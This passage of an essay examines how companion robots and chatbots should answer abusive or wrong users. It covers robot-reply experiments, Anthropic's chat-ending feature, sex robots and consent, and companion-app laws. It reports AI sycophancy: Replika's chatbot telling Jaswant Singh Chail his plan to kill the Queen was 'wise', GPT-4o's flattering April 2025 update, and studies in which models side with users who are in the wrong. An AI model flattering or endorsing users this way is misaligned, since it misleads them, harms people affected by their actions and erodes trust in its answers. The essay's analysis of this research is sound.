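Arguing back again made the robot more credible than the flat reply, with a Bayes factor of about 8. This time it did so for men as well as women, and the data favoured a benefit that did not vary with gender or country. The evidence on the attacking reply was inconclusive, although the paper's discussion says that arguing beat attacking, which the results don't establish. None of the replies noticeably changed the adults' own views about women and computing, so the change seen in the boys did not reappear.

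Participants then chose the reply they thought best from a list of four kinds. The most popular choice in all three countries was sympathy without an apology, such as "I understand why you might feel that way". Among American women, 82 per cent chose it. No woman in Sweden or the United States wanted Sara to apologise, but about a quarter of the women in Japan and a slightly higher proportion of the men there did.

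Arguing back was not on the list, so we don't know whether people would have preferred it to sympathy. Joan's robot could combine the two by saying, "I know you're annoyed about the whisky, but I don't like being called that." The second half would be a pretence, though, because the robot has no likes or dislikes. It could avoid the pretence by saying, "I know you're annoyed, but there's no need for that."

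An apology may help make an abusive user feel guilty. Work in Korea by Chin and colleagues, which the follow-up reviews, suggests that abusers feel guiltiest when software responds with sympathy, and most of the sympathetic replies in that work were also apologies. Winkle and colleagues object that when a female-sounding machine apologises for being insulted, it presents women as tolerant of bad treatment. So even if an apology is the best reply for the abuser, it may be bad for other people who hear it.

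All these results come from onlookers rather than people who insulted the robot in person, and neither experiment measured whether the man would have stopped. The man also made a claim about women that Sara could contradict, and a young woman was sitting beside him. Joan makes no such claim when she calls her robot a stupid bitch, and there is no bystander to support. This weakens the case for arguing back, though neither experiment gives any reason for the robot to thank her.

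### Whether contempt for machines spreads to people

The usual argument against servile machines resembles one that Immanuel Kant made about animals. Kant thought that a man who shoots his dog once it is too old to work does the dog no wrong, but damages his own humanity. The argument about machines is that people treat a talking robot partly as they would treat a person. A person who is insulted usually argues, sulks or leaves. If a robot responds sweetly instead, its user can practise contempt every day without facing those reactions, and may come to expect the same patience from other people, especially from women if the robot has a woman's voice.

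Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues (2022) warn that abuse of robots that people perceive as gendered may reinforce violence against women. They present this as a risk for designers to guard against, but have not shown that it happens.

The first step of the argument has decent support. In the studies of robot abuse described earlier, people felt guilty about shaking a robot that cried out. Some researchers have also found that abusing a robot can distress onlookers. The last step, from machines to people, is much harder to establish.

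Winkle's two experiments offer only indirect evidence here. If a robot that stands up for women can make boys less biased, one that tolerates sexism might make them more biased. But the evidence that boys became less biased is thin, and the effect did not appear in adults. A Japanese study by Maeda and colleagues also suggests that people may not copy robots as they copy each other. People who watched a human pick up litter were less inclined to drop any themselves, while people who watched a robot do it felt less guilty about littering.

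The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot, described earlier, also suggests that slow influence of this kind is weak. A submissive tone of voice sends an even weaker message than a covert argument, so it is unlikely to change people's attitudes much by itself.

But that comparison misses part of Kant's point. The chatbot's users only read, whereas a person who abuses a robot acts, and people form habits by acting. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to follow people who regularly insult their machines and see how they treat waiters, colleagues or partners a year later. They would also need to establish whether abusing robots makes people crueler, because people who are already cruel to others may be cruel to robots too. Others may swear at a machine to avoid swearing at their family.

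It is therefore unproven that rudeness to robots carries over to people. That possibility would be a poor reason to punish anyone who is rude to a robot, but it is a better reason to choose the robot's reply with care, because changing a few words is easy. A flat answer deprives the user of little except a flirtatious response to their insult. If a child is in the room, the robot has a stronger reason to say that the remark was unkind, since the child may still be learning how to speak to people.

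### Closing the conversation

A machine can also stop talking. In August 2025 the American AI company Anthropic gave two of its Claude language models the ability to end a chat. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company did this mainly for the models' sake. Anthropic was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but wanted to take easy precautions "in case such welfare is possible".

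Anthropic's evidence came from tests of Claude Opus 4 before its release. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. In simulations, it tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic's examples are requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with large-scale violence. These are requests to harm other people, so they are weaker evidence about how the model responds to an ordinary insult.

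Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It should not do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Anthropic has since turned the precaution into a rule for users. On 8 October, it announced in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that its policy would address abusive behaviour towards its models from 12 November. The new clause forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", according to Goa (2026) in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. It exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by ending the chat, and the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning anyone, according to Sood (2026)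 in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*. When Goa wrote in October, Anthropic had published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations.

SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) asks whether the ban protects the model, the person typing, or everyone else, including the people that person talks to later. The essay begins with a hobby project called the AI Torture Chamber, which went viral in September 2026. Its software takes a set of numbers from research on how language models represent pain and injects them into a small model while it is running. At six times the baseline dose, the model wrote that it was broken and didn't know if it could handle it. Many people who read this were upset and wanted the project shut down.

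Their reaction is good evidence that such output affects humans but poor evidence that the model suffered, because a model trained on human writing could produce those words whether or not it felt anything. According to Goa, Claude Opus 4.6 gives itself a 15 to 20 per cent chance of being conscious, and the same caution applies to that estimate.

Anthropic's precaution is reasonable if there is even a small chance that the model has interests, because closing a chat window barely inconveniences a user who can reopen it in a second. For the same reason, the feature does little to reform a user who enjoys tormenting Claude.

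Leaving has some advantages as a way for the robot to refuse. The robot accuses no one, so it largely avoids the question of whether a robot has standing to blame anyone. Leaving also can't turn into a quarrel, as an insult from the robot might.

But a companion robot can't copy the arrangement as it stands, because Joan has no other robot to turn to. If hers went to its charger every time she swore at it, she might miss her tablets or fall without anyone noticing. It could end the conversation but continue the care, saying, "I'm going to be quiet for ten minutes. I'll still come if you need help." Even that needs caution, because ten minutes of silence might be a punishment for a lonely person with no one else to talk to at home. If a user with dementia shouts because she is frightened, the robot should stay calm and find out what is wrong, as a good nurse would.

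### Sex robots that ask for consent

Most companion robots can easily turn down a sexual demand and stay polite by saying, "I don't do that," and changing the subject. Refusing is harder for a sex robot because its owner bought it for sex, but a robot that always agrees may be a bad model for sex with people. *Reprogramming consent*, a study of posts on a RealDoll owners' forum about an AI companion app, reports critics' fear that dolls could erode norms about consent if they become more lifelike without becoming more realistic.

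RealDoll, an American company that has made silicone sex dolls since 1996, says it wants to teach those norms. Its next robots "won't have sex until you've learned about consent", according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (2026). Sue Ennis, who took over the company in March 2026, said some of them will be able to give spoken lessons. Twelve owners were testing early versions in October, and Ennis expects the robots to cost 21,000 to 24,000 dollars.

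Ennis had already described the thinking behind the company's on-screen companions in Morgentaler and Brandon's *Interview With the President of the World's Biggest Sex Doll Company* (2026). The companions refuse violent talk and anything to do with minors, and the company designed them "with friction in mind", to imitate the friction between people. She presents them as a way to practise intimacy and a complement to human relationships. Some of her customers, however, send emails asking for a companion that has a crush on them, finds them fascinating and wants to talk until late at night.

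Lessons in consent could help an owner who has never had a partner learn to ask first, notice hesitation and stop without sulking. He could rehearse the words in private, without embarrassment if he makes a mistake. People practise difficult conversations with actors for similar reasons, and the practice can help even if the actor's reluctance isn't real.

Consent is a person's own decision about a particular act, and they can withdraw it at any moment. If a robot agrees to everything once its owner has completed a course on consent, its behaviour contradicts what the course taught. The owner may learn that he only needs to obtain consent once.

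A robot that could refuse at any time would be a better teacher, and the inventor Sergi Santos has tried to build one. Dazed's *One of the world's most famous sex robots* describes his robot Samantha, to which he added a "dummy mode" for when she was too tired or her partner was too aggressive. But her tiredness is programmed, and an owner can learn how it works. If compliments or a gentler touch reliably end dummy mode, he may treat her refusal as a problem to solve and her consent as the reward. The drinks-can robot had the same flaw, because a user could overcome its refusal by giving the order a fourth time. Some owners might even enjoy the refusal as part of a game in which they overcome it.

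The owner can also ignore the robot's refusal. The new RealDolls are essentially dolls with robotic heads that talk, blink and turn, so they can say no but can't push anyone away or leave the room. An owner who carries on anyway would be practising the behaviour the refusal was meant to prevent, whereas a doll that never spoke would at least not have given him a refusal to disregard.

Designers could reduce this danger by making the refusal final for the evening, so that no phrase or gift reverses it, and by having the head shut down instead of pleading. The robot should not act out fear or pain, because a cruel owner could enjoy that. Even so, the company would be selling a very expensive machine that sometimes disappoints its buyer, and he could always switch off the head and keep using the body.

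We don't know whether any of this changes how owners treat people, and a test with twelve volunteers can't settle it. A useful trial would give similar robots to two larger groups, with lessons and refusals for only one of them, and ask the participants' human partners months later whether the participants listened when told no. Buyers who don't want lessons can choose another product from the same company. SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's Logan* (2026) reports that its new male doll costs 6,999 dollars and doesn't connect to anything, talk or vibrate. If the main danger is that owners get used to overriding a refusal, Logan may be the safer product because it doesn't simulate consent or refusal.

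## Companion chatbots that agree with their users

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. For the previous three weeks he had been confiding in Sarai, a partner he had created on the companion chatbot app Replika. Companion chatbots are software without a body, but people use them for the same kind of lasting relationship as a companion robot. Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, according to Melley's *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (2023).

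### The chatbot's part in the Windsor plot

When Chail told Sarai that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered, "That's very wise." He asked whether he would be able to do it, and it said, "Yes, you will." LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence* reports both replies. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) adds that when Chail asked whether he was mad or delusional, Sarai said it didn't think so. Three days before the attack, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.

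But Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he used the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard found that by Christmas Day Chail had become psychotic and believed he was talking to an angel through the app, but that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill.

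Sarai may still have strengthened his resolve. One psychiatrist thought that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. A psychiatrist for the prosecution disagreed with much of that diagnosis but also thought Sarai's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions.

Sarai may also have helped to stop Chail. On 11 December, when he said he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and then decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan.

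"Encouraged by an AI chatbot" is a fair description of the conversation, but Chail might have gone to Windsor without that encouragement. Sarai affectionately told him both that his plan was wise and that he should live, even though he expected the plan to kill him. It seems to have supported whatever he was feeling at the time. This was especially dangerous because, by his own account, he had been lying to almost everyone else. A friend who heard the plan could have argued with him or called the police.

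### How approval turns into flattery

A company can produce a sycophantic chatbot without wanting one. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes how it trains the models behind ChatGPT:

1. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text.
2. It trains this model on good example responses, which people or other models have written.
3. It gives the model prompts and scores its responses with several reward signals. These cover, for instance, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
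4. It adjusts the model so that responses with high scores become more likely and those with low scores less likely.

Flattery can enter at the third step, because people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them to one that is right. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he took forty pounds from his mother's handbag and that she is making a fuss about nothing. It could tell him that she has good reason to be upset, or that she is overreacting. The numbers here are invented:

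| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score for quality | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Share of users who would approve | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if quality counts for 90% and approval for 10% | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Total if quality counts for 40% and approval for 60% | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Training makes candour more common with the first set of weights and flattery more common with the second. The increase in flattery affects millions of conversations besides this one.

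Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before OpenAI released the update, a few of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, though none specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

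OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment. The company thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse. It has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from the effects of the other factors.

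In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement, but a user could be satisfied for years with a companion that always took his side. A chatbot trained to win its users' affection may behave like the flatterers Plutarch warned about, even if nobody at the company intended this.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

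The best evidence of how such agreement affects ordinary people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, using another model to classify the responses.

| Messages from users | Number | Human endorsement | Average endorsement by the models |
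|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Accounts of quarrels in which readers of an online forum had blamed the writer | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | no figure | 47% |

The paper's main result is that models affirm users 49 per cent more often than humans do. This figure appears to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, rather than a relative increase. The table uses the gap in percentage points to calculate its figure of 87 per cent for general advice.

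The percentages also leave out responses that took no clear side. A typical model explicitly approved or disapproved of only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly one in ten overall. That is much less than half, but still far too many. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral responses as approval.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum, without knowing that its readers had blamed the person they were playing. Participants then read a response that approved or disapproved of their conduct, and wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. In the third, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

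The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were on a 1-to-7 scale when the response was sycophantic. Repairing the quarrel meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a supposed human or AI author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
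| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Seventy-five per cent of those who had read a disapproving response apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one. The sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice. Many called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". A company that relied on these ratings would have reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic.

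Some participants read a warm, human-like response and others a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make peace. It also made no difference whether they thought a person or an AI had written the response. Their judgment changed because the response agreed with them. This supports treating a companion robot's politeness and whether it pleases its user as separate questions.

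The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame for the real quarrels, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions straight after one conversation, so we don't know how many people later apologised, or what a year of such conversations would do.

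### Training a model to be warm

Even if friendly wording doesn't make flattery more harmful, training a model to be warm might also change what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 responses from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in warmer language while keeping the content. They trained five models on the rewritten responses, then compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

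| Questions about | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of the averages in the results.)

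The gap grew when users showed emotion. Warm models had error rates 11.9 points higher than the originals when a message expressed sadness, but only 5.2 points higher when it expressed admiration for the model. Warm models were also more likely to accept a user's mistake. In the paper's example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and says they are right. Companion chatbots attract people who are sad or lonely, so their makers should worry about this pattern more than anyone.

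Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' additional errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test. Warm responses were shorter, but that explained little of the difference in errors. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so retraining alone did not seem to cause the warm models' additional errors.

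The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models. So a warm companion might still refuse to help with a theft but fail to correct a user who is wrong about his medicine.

### Whether warmth has to cost honesty

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, think the training data caused most of these declines. They trained three small models on conversations from the same public collection, with the original responses in one version and warmer responses in another. Training on the original responses did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. For example, one model's truthfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version. They argue that long, casual conversations prepare models poorly for tests made of single factual questions.

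Differences between the two studies may explain their results. Ibrahim and colleagues used their cold version only on larger models, and small models may be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also trained on almost ten times as many conversations. Finally, the cold responses used by Ibrahim and colleagues were concise and direct as well as unemotional, which may have helped their models stay accurate.

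Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that constant warmth has a cost. They trained the same three models on material closer to the test questions. In one version every response was warm. In the other the tone depended on the subject, so that it was direct for mathematics, firm when a user was fishing for agreement, and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the results were:

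| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The always-warm version was the least honest in all three cases. In a preliminary experiment with one model, directly rewarding empathy also made the model less honest and worse at recalling facts.

So training a model to sound warm in every situation often makes it less honest, but none of this shows that warmth and integrity must conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues say that other methods might not have the same effect, and they suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. Similarly, in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained models on conversations in which difficult users received calm, friendly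 answers. The models stayed warm and became better at resisting harmful requests.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the two can be compatible. It distinguishes sycophancy from receptiveness, which means showing that you have considered someone's view even if you reject it. Suppose a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. A sycophantic model would call the poem excellent, while a receptive one would say that it can see why he likes the poem but thinks the poem has serious flaws.

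Isley and colleagues used a language model to rewrite forum comments that told people they were in the wrong. The rewrites were more receptive, and 97.9 per cent kept the same verdict. In an experiment with 200 people, the receptive versions of human comments scored 1.50 points higher for quality than the originals on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.13 points for comments by language models, which tend to be polite already. Participants also thought the person in the wrong would be more likely to listen to a receptive comment.

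Simply telling a model to be more receptive can make it give in more often. Isley and colleagues largely avoided this by first anchoring the model to its own judgment. Jackson and Williams's remedy for the robot that asked which computer to knock over similarly has it check whether a request is acceptable before choosing what to say. A companion robot could likewise decide whether its user is wrong before deciding how kindly to say so.

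### How sycophantic newer models are

The same study shows that some tests of sycophancy can give a chatbot a bad score partly for being polite. A common benchmark called ELEPHANT counts a response as socially sycophantic if it protects the user's self-image when criticism is due, for example by validating the user's feelings or softening the criticism. The receptive comments scored as much more sycophantic than the originals, even though they still told people they were wrong.

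One of ELEPHANT's measures avoids this problem. The model receives the same quarrel twice, told once from each side, and has to give only a verdict. It fails if it tells both people that they are not at fault, whatever its tone.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used this and the other ELEPHANT measures to compare the consumer websites of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, with up to about 7.6 times the odds of sycophancy. DeepSeek was an exception on the two-sided quarrels, siding with both people 43 per cent of the time on its website and 82.3 per cent through its programming interface. A company that builds a companion on one of these models therefore can't assume the model will behave as it does in the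 maker's own app.

The personality a company gives its chatbot also affects how often it agrees with users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with an objective persona sided with both people in 19 per cent of quarrels. The ordinary version did so in 25 per cent, and a mildly sycophantic persona in 41 per cent.

Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. In a report that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. People are likely to talk to a companion chatbot about relationships, so the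 overall figure is probably too low for that use.

Models seem less likely to give in to users on some medical questions. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* reports that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, gave sycophantic answers 7.1 per cent of the time when simulated users challenged a correct treatment. These tests measure different things, so their percentages can't be used to rank the models. Nobody seems to have used newer models to fully repeat Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, so we know more about how often newer models flatter people than about how that flattery affects people.

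Designers may have less to gain from flattery than they think. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people found critical responses the least warm, but beyond a certain point, more flattery did not make a response seem warmer. The exception was conflict in personal relationships, where the most extreme flattery seemed warmer again. Taking the user's side in these conflicts can do a lot of harm to someone else.

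### What the companies tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to flatter people and not to tell even the white lies that many people consider polite. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put it compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that the assistant is there to help users, not to flatter them or agree with them all the time, and that the facts in its answer should not depend on how they phrase the question.

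Their advice on declining is also similar. Anthropic wants Claude to be open about declining, and not to present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons. OpenAI asks for short, neutral refusals that don't lecture the user. Both approaches are closer to the polite but clear refusals that people preferred in the experiments with the paycode than to the rebukes that Zhu and colleagues recommend. A robot that followed either set of rules would tell the man plainly that it won't take the forty pounds, and it probably wouldn't tell him he should be ashamed of asking.

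A written rule against sycophancy is not enough by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The company had no test that would block a release for sycophancy, and it used a reward signal that favoured it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy as part of its release process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to hold back a launch.

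### What changes when the chatbot has a body

A companion robot that runs on a language model may have the same tendency to agree with people. A check on its actions won't prevent this. The robot could refuse to take the forty pounds from the handbag and then, after the son took it himself, assure him that his mother was overreacting.

None of these studies used a robot. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy had a similar effect whether the response sounded like a person or a machine, which is some reason to expect a similar effect from a robot. But a robot's physical presence is very different from a warm writing style. It might make the robot's approval more persuasive, or the owner might take the robot less seriously than a chatbot because it looks like a toy seal.

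The effects of long-term use are also unknown. The participants were 38 years old on average and had one short conversation, while an older person may live with a robot for years. The robot would need to remember its user to be good company, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. A manufacturer could also train the robot on signs of approval that a chatbot doesn't receive, such as smiles or how long its owner stays in the room. That might produce the same problem as the thumbs-up ratings, and the owner wouldn't know he was giving a rating.

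A robot in a shared home has an advantage over a chatbot because it may have heard both sides of a quarrel or seen what happened. It would also be easier to catch if it told the son and his mother separately that each was in the right, because they might tell each other what it said.

Someone who lives alone has no such protection. Suppose Joan, whose daughter worries about her drinking, complains to her robot after a phone call that her daughter does nothing but nag. If the robot agrees, Joan may feel better that night but be less willing to call her daughter in the morning. The robot could instead say, "That sounds like a horrible phone call. I think she's frightened you'll fall again."

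## What regulators require of companion apps and talking toys

If Joan's robot took her side against her daughter every evening until they stopped speaking, its maker might be breaking Chinese law, but probably not the AI companion laws that California and New York passed in 2025. None of these laws requires a companion to please its user. The Chinese rules forbid some ways of pleasing people, while the American laws mainly require makers to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to tell suicidal users about a crisis line.

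### China's ban on excessive catering

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer the public ongoing emotional interaction. Customer-service bots and homework tools are exempt as long as they don't offer such interaction.

The most relevant clause is in Article 8, which three sources word differently. In the law firm Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the clause prohibits "excessively catering to users", making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and harming their relationships with real people. The "and" would require a regulator to show all of these. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*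 (2026) uses "or", which would make excessive catering illegal by itself. In シティユーワ法律事務所's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), excessive catering makes users dependent, which then damages their relationships.

The rule probably prohibits flattery only when it makes users dependent and drives away their friends, since the drafters had no need to mention dependence or lost friends if flattery alone was enough. On this reading, a companion could tell Joan once that her daughter was a nag without breaking the rule. Its maker would violate the rule only if such remarks made Joan dependent on the companion and drove her family away.

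Other clauses forbid the company to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service. It also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, which would probably rule out a robot that sobbed to stop its owner cancelling a subscription.

The Measures forbid verbal abuse that harms a user's dignity and mental health, but they don't require politeness. A robot could still tell a man that taking his mother's money is wrong, though calling him an idiot would be more likely to break that rule.

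In China, a companion must also obey a user who asks to leave. Whether the user asks by voice, keyword or button, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This rule would make it hard to sell a companion that begs people not to switch it off, as the NAO robot did.

The fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 dollars) if someone's life or health suffers. But regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service. Two large companies, ByteDance and Alibaba, withdrew the companions that users had created on their apps before the rules took effect, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*.

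### Whether a robot or a toy counts

The Measures do not mention robots or toys. The December 2025 draft (国家互联网信息办公室, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*) covered "products or services", but the final version refers only to services. The change may matter little, because a talking toy usually depends on an online service, and the Measures cover emotional companionship by audio as well as text.

Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun seem to expect regulation to cover toys. In their commentary *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) give children's companion toys as the typical example of emotional AI with a body. They advise companies to check every set of rules that fits a product, so a care robot with a realistic face might have to meet rules on emotional interaction, virtual humans and physical safety. They think a body doesn't necessarily make users more dependent, since people can project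 their feelings more freely onto a voice or text. In their view, the new dangers are that a robot can bump into people and is always in the room, recording.

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that China's draft rules banned simulating family relationships for elderly users. That would have been a particular problem for a doll like Hyodol, which talks like a grandchild. The final Measures dropped this ban and encourage companionship services for older people. They ban virtual relatives and virtual partners only for minors.

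### What California and New York ask for

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition doesn't exclude robots. The law exempts a stand-alone voice assistant, but only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to stir its user's emotions. A kitchen speaker that sets timers is therefore exempt, but a talking toy bear that remembers a child's name and asks about her day probably isn't.

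New York's law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters.

| | China | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying it is a machine | Always | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always to known minors | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours |
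| Reminders during long use | Every two hours | Every three hours, for known minors | Only the notice above |
| User at risk of suicide | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service |
| Special rules for minors | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14; a minors' mode | Reminders and limits on sexual content | None |
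| Flattery | Forbidden if excessive and harmful | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Penalty | Fines, or an order to stop the service | Users can sue for at least 1,000 dollars per violation | Up to 15,000 dollars a day |

California came closer to regulating flattery than the table shows. The July 2025 version of the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) would have required companies to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, according to a legislative analysis. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes another version that required regular independent audits. Neither requirement is in the law that the governor signed in October 2025.

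Since then, California has concentrated on children. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed 13 more bills, one of which limits teenagers' interactions with chatbots, according to CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). That day, Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son Adam, who died by suicide in 2025, to an event for the new laws. The Associated Press's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that a chatbot had "coached" him.

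Companies may also face claims under older laws. 段 and colleagues report that a federal court in Florida allowed claims about the design of the Character.AI companion app to proceed under product liability, the law on defective goods. They add that Italy's data-protection authority fined Replika, the app Jaswant Singh Chail used, 5 million euros.

### The request that the laws leave out

If the man who took forty pounds from his mother's handbag asked a companion app to help him invent an excuse, neither SB 243 nor New York's law would cover the request. The app could refuse, help him or praise him for his cunning.

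China's rules are broader. They require services to respect public morality, and they forbid content that incites crime or infringes other people's lawful rights. A regulator could perhaps use these clauses against an app that coached the son in theft. But the clauses concern the content a service generates, so they apply poorly to a robot that silently fetches the money.

Chail's case shows a more serious gap. He told his chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen and that he would probably die. Under SB 243, the second statement might have triggered a referral to a crisis line, but the first would not have, because the required protocol covers only suicide and self-harm. China's ban on inciting crime would probably have covered the chatbot's reply that his plan was wise, but the duty to step in under China's rules mainly concerns dangers to the user, such as suicide or a major loss of property.

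The Chinese duty is otherwise much stronger than the American ones. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming words and encourage them to seek help. If it finds clear signs that their life is in danger, it must also contact their guardian or emergency contact, whose details it can collect at registration. Contacting someone could save a user who would ignore a phone number on a screen, but the rule could also stop people from confiding, especially if the emergency contact is a husband the user is afraid of. A companion should at least explain the rule before a user needs it, as Joan's robot should with falls.

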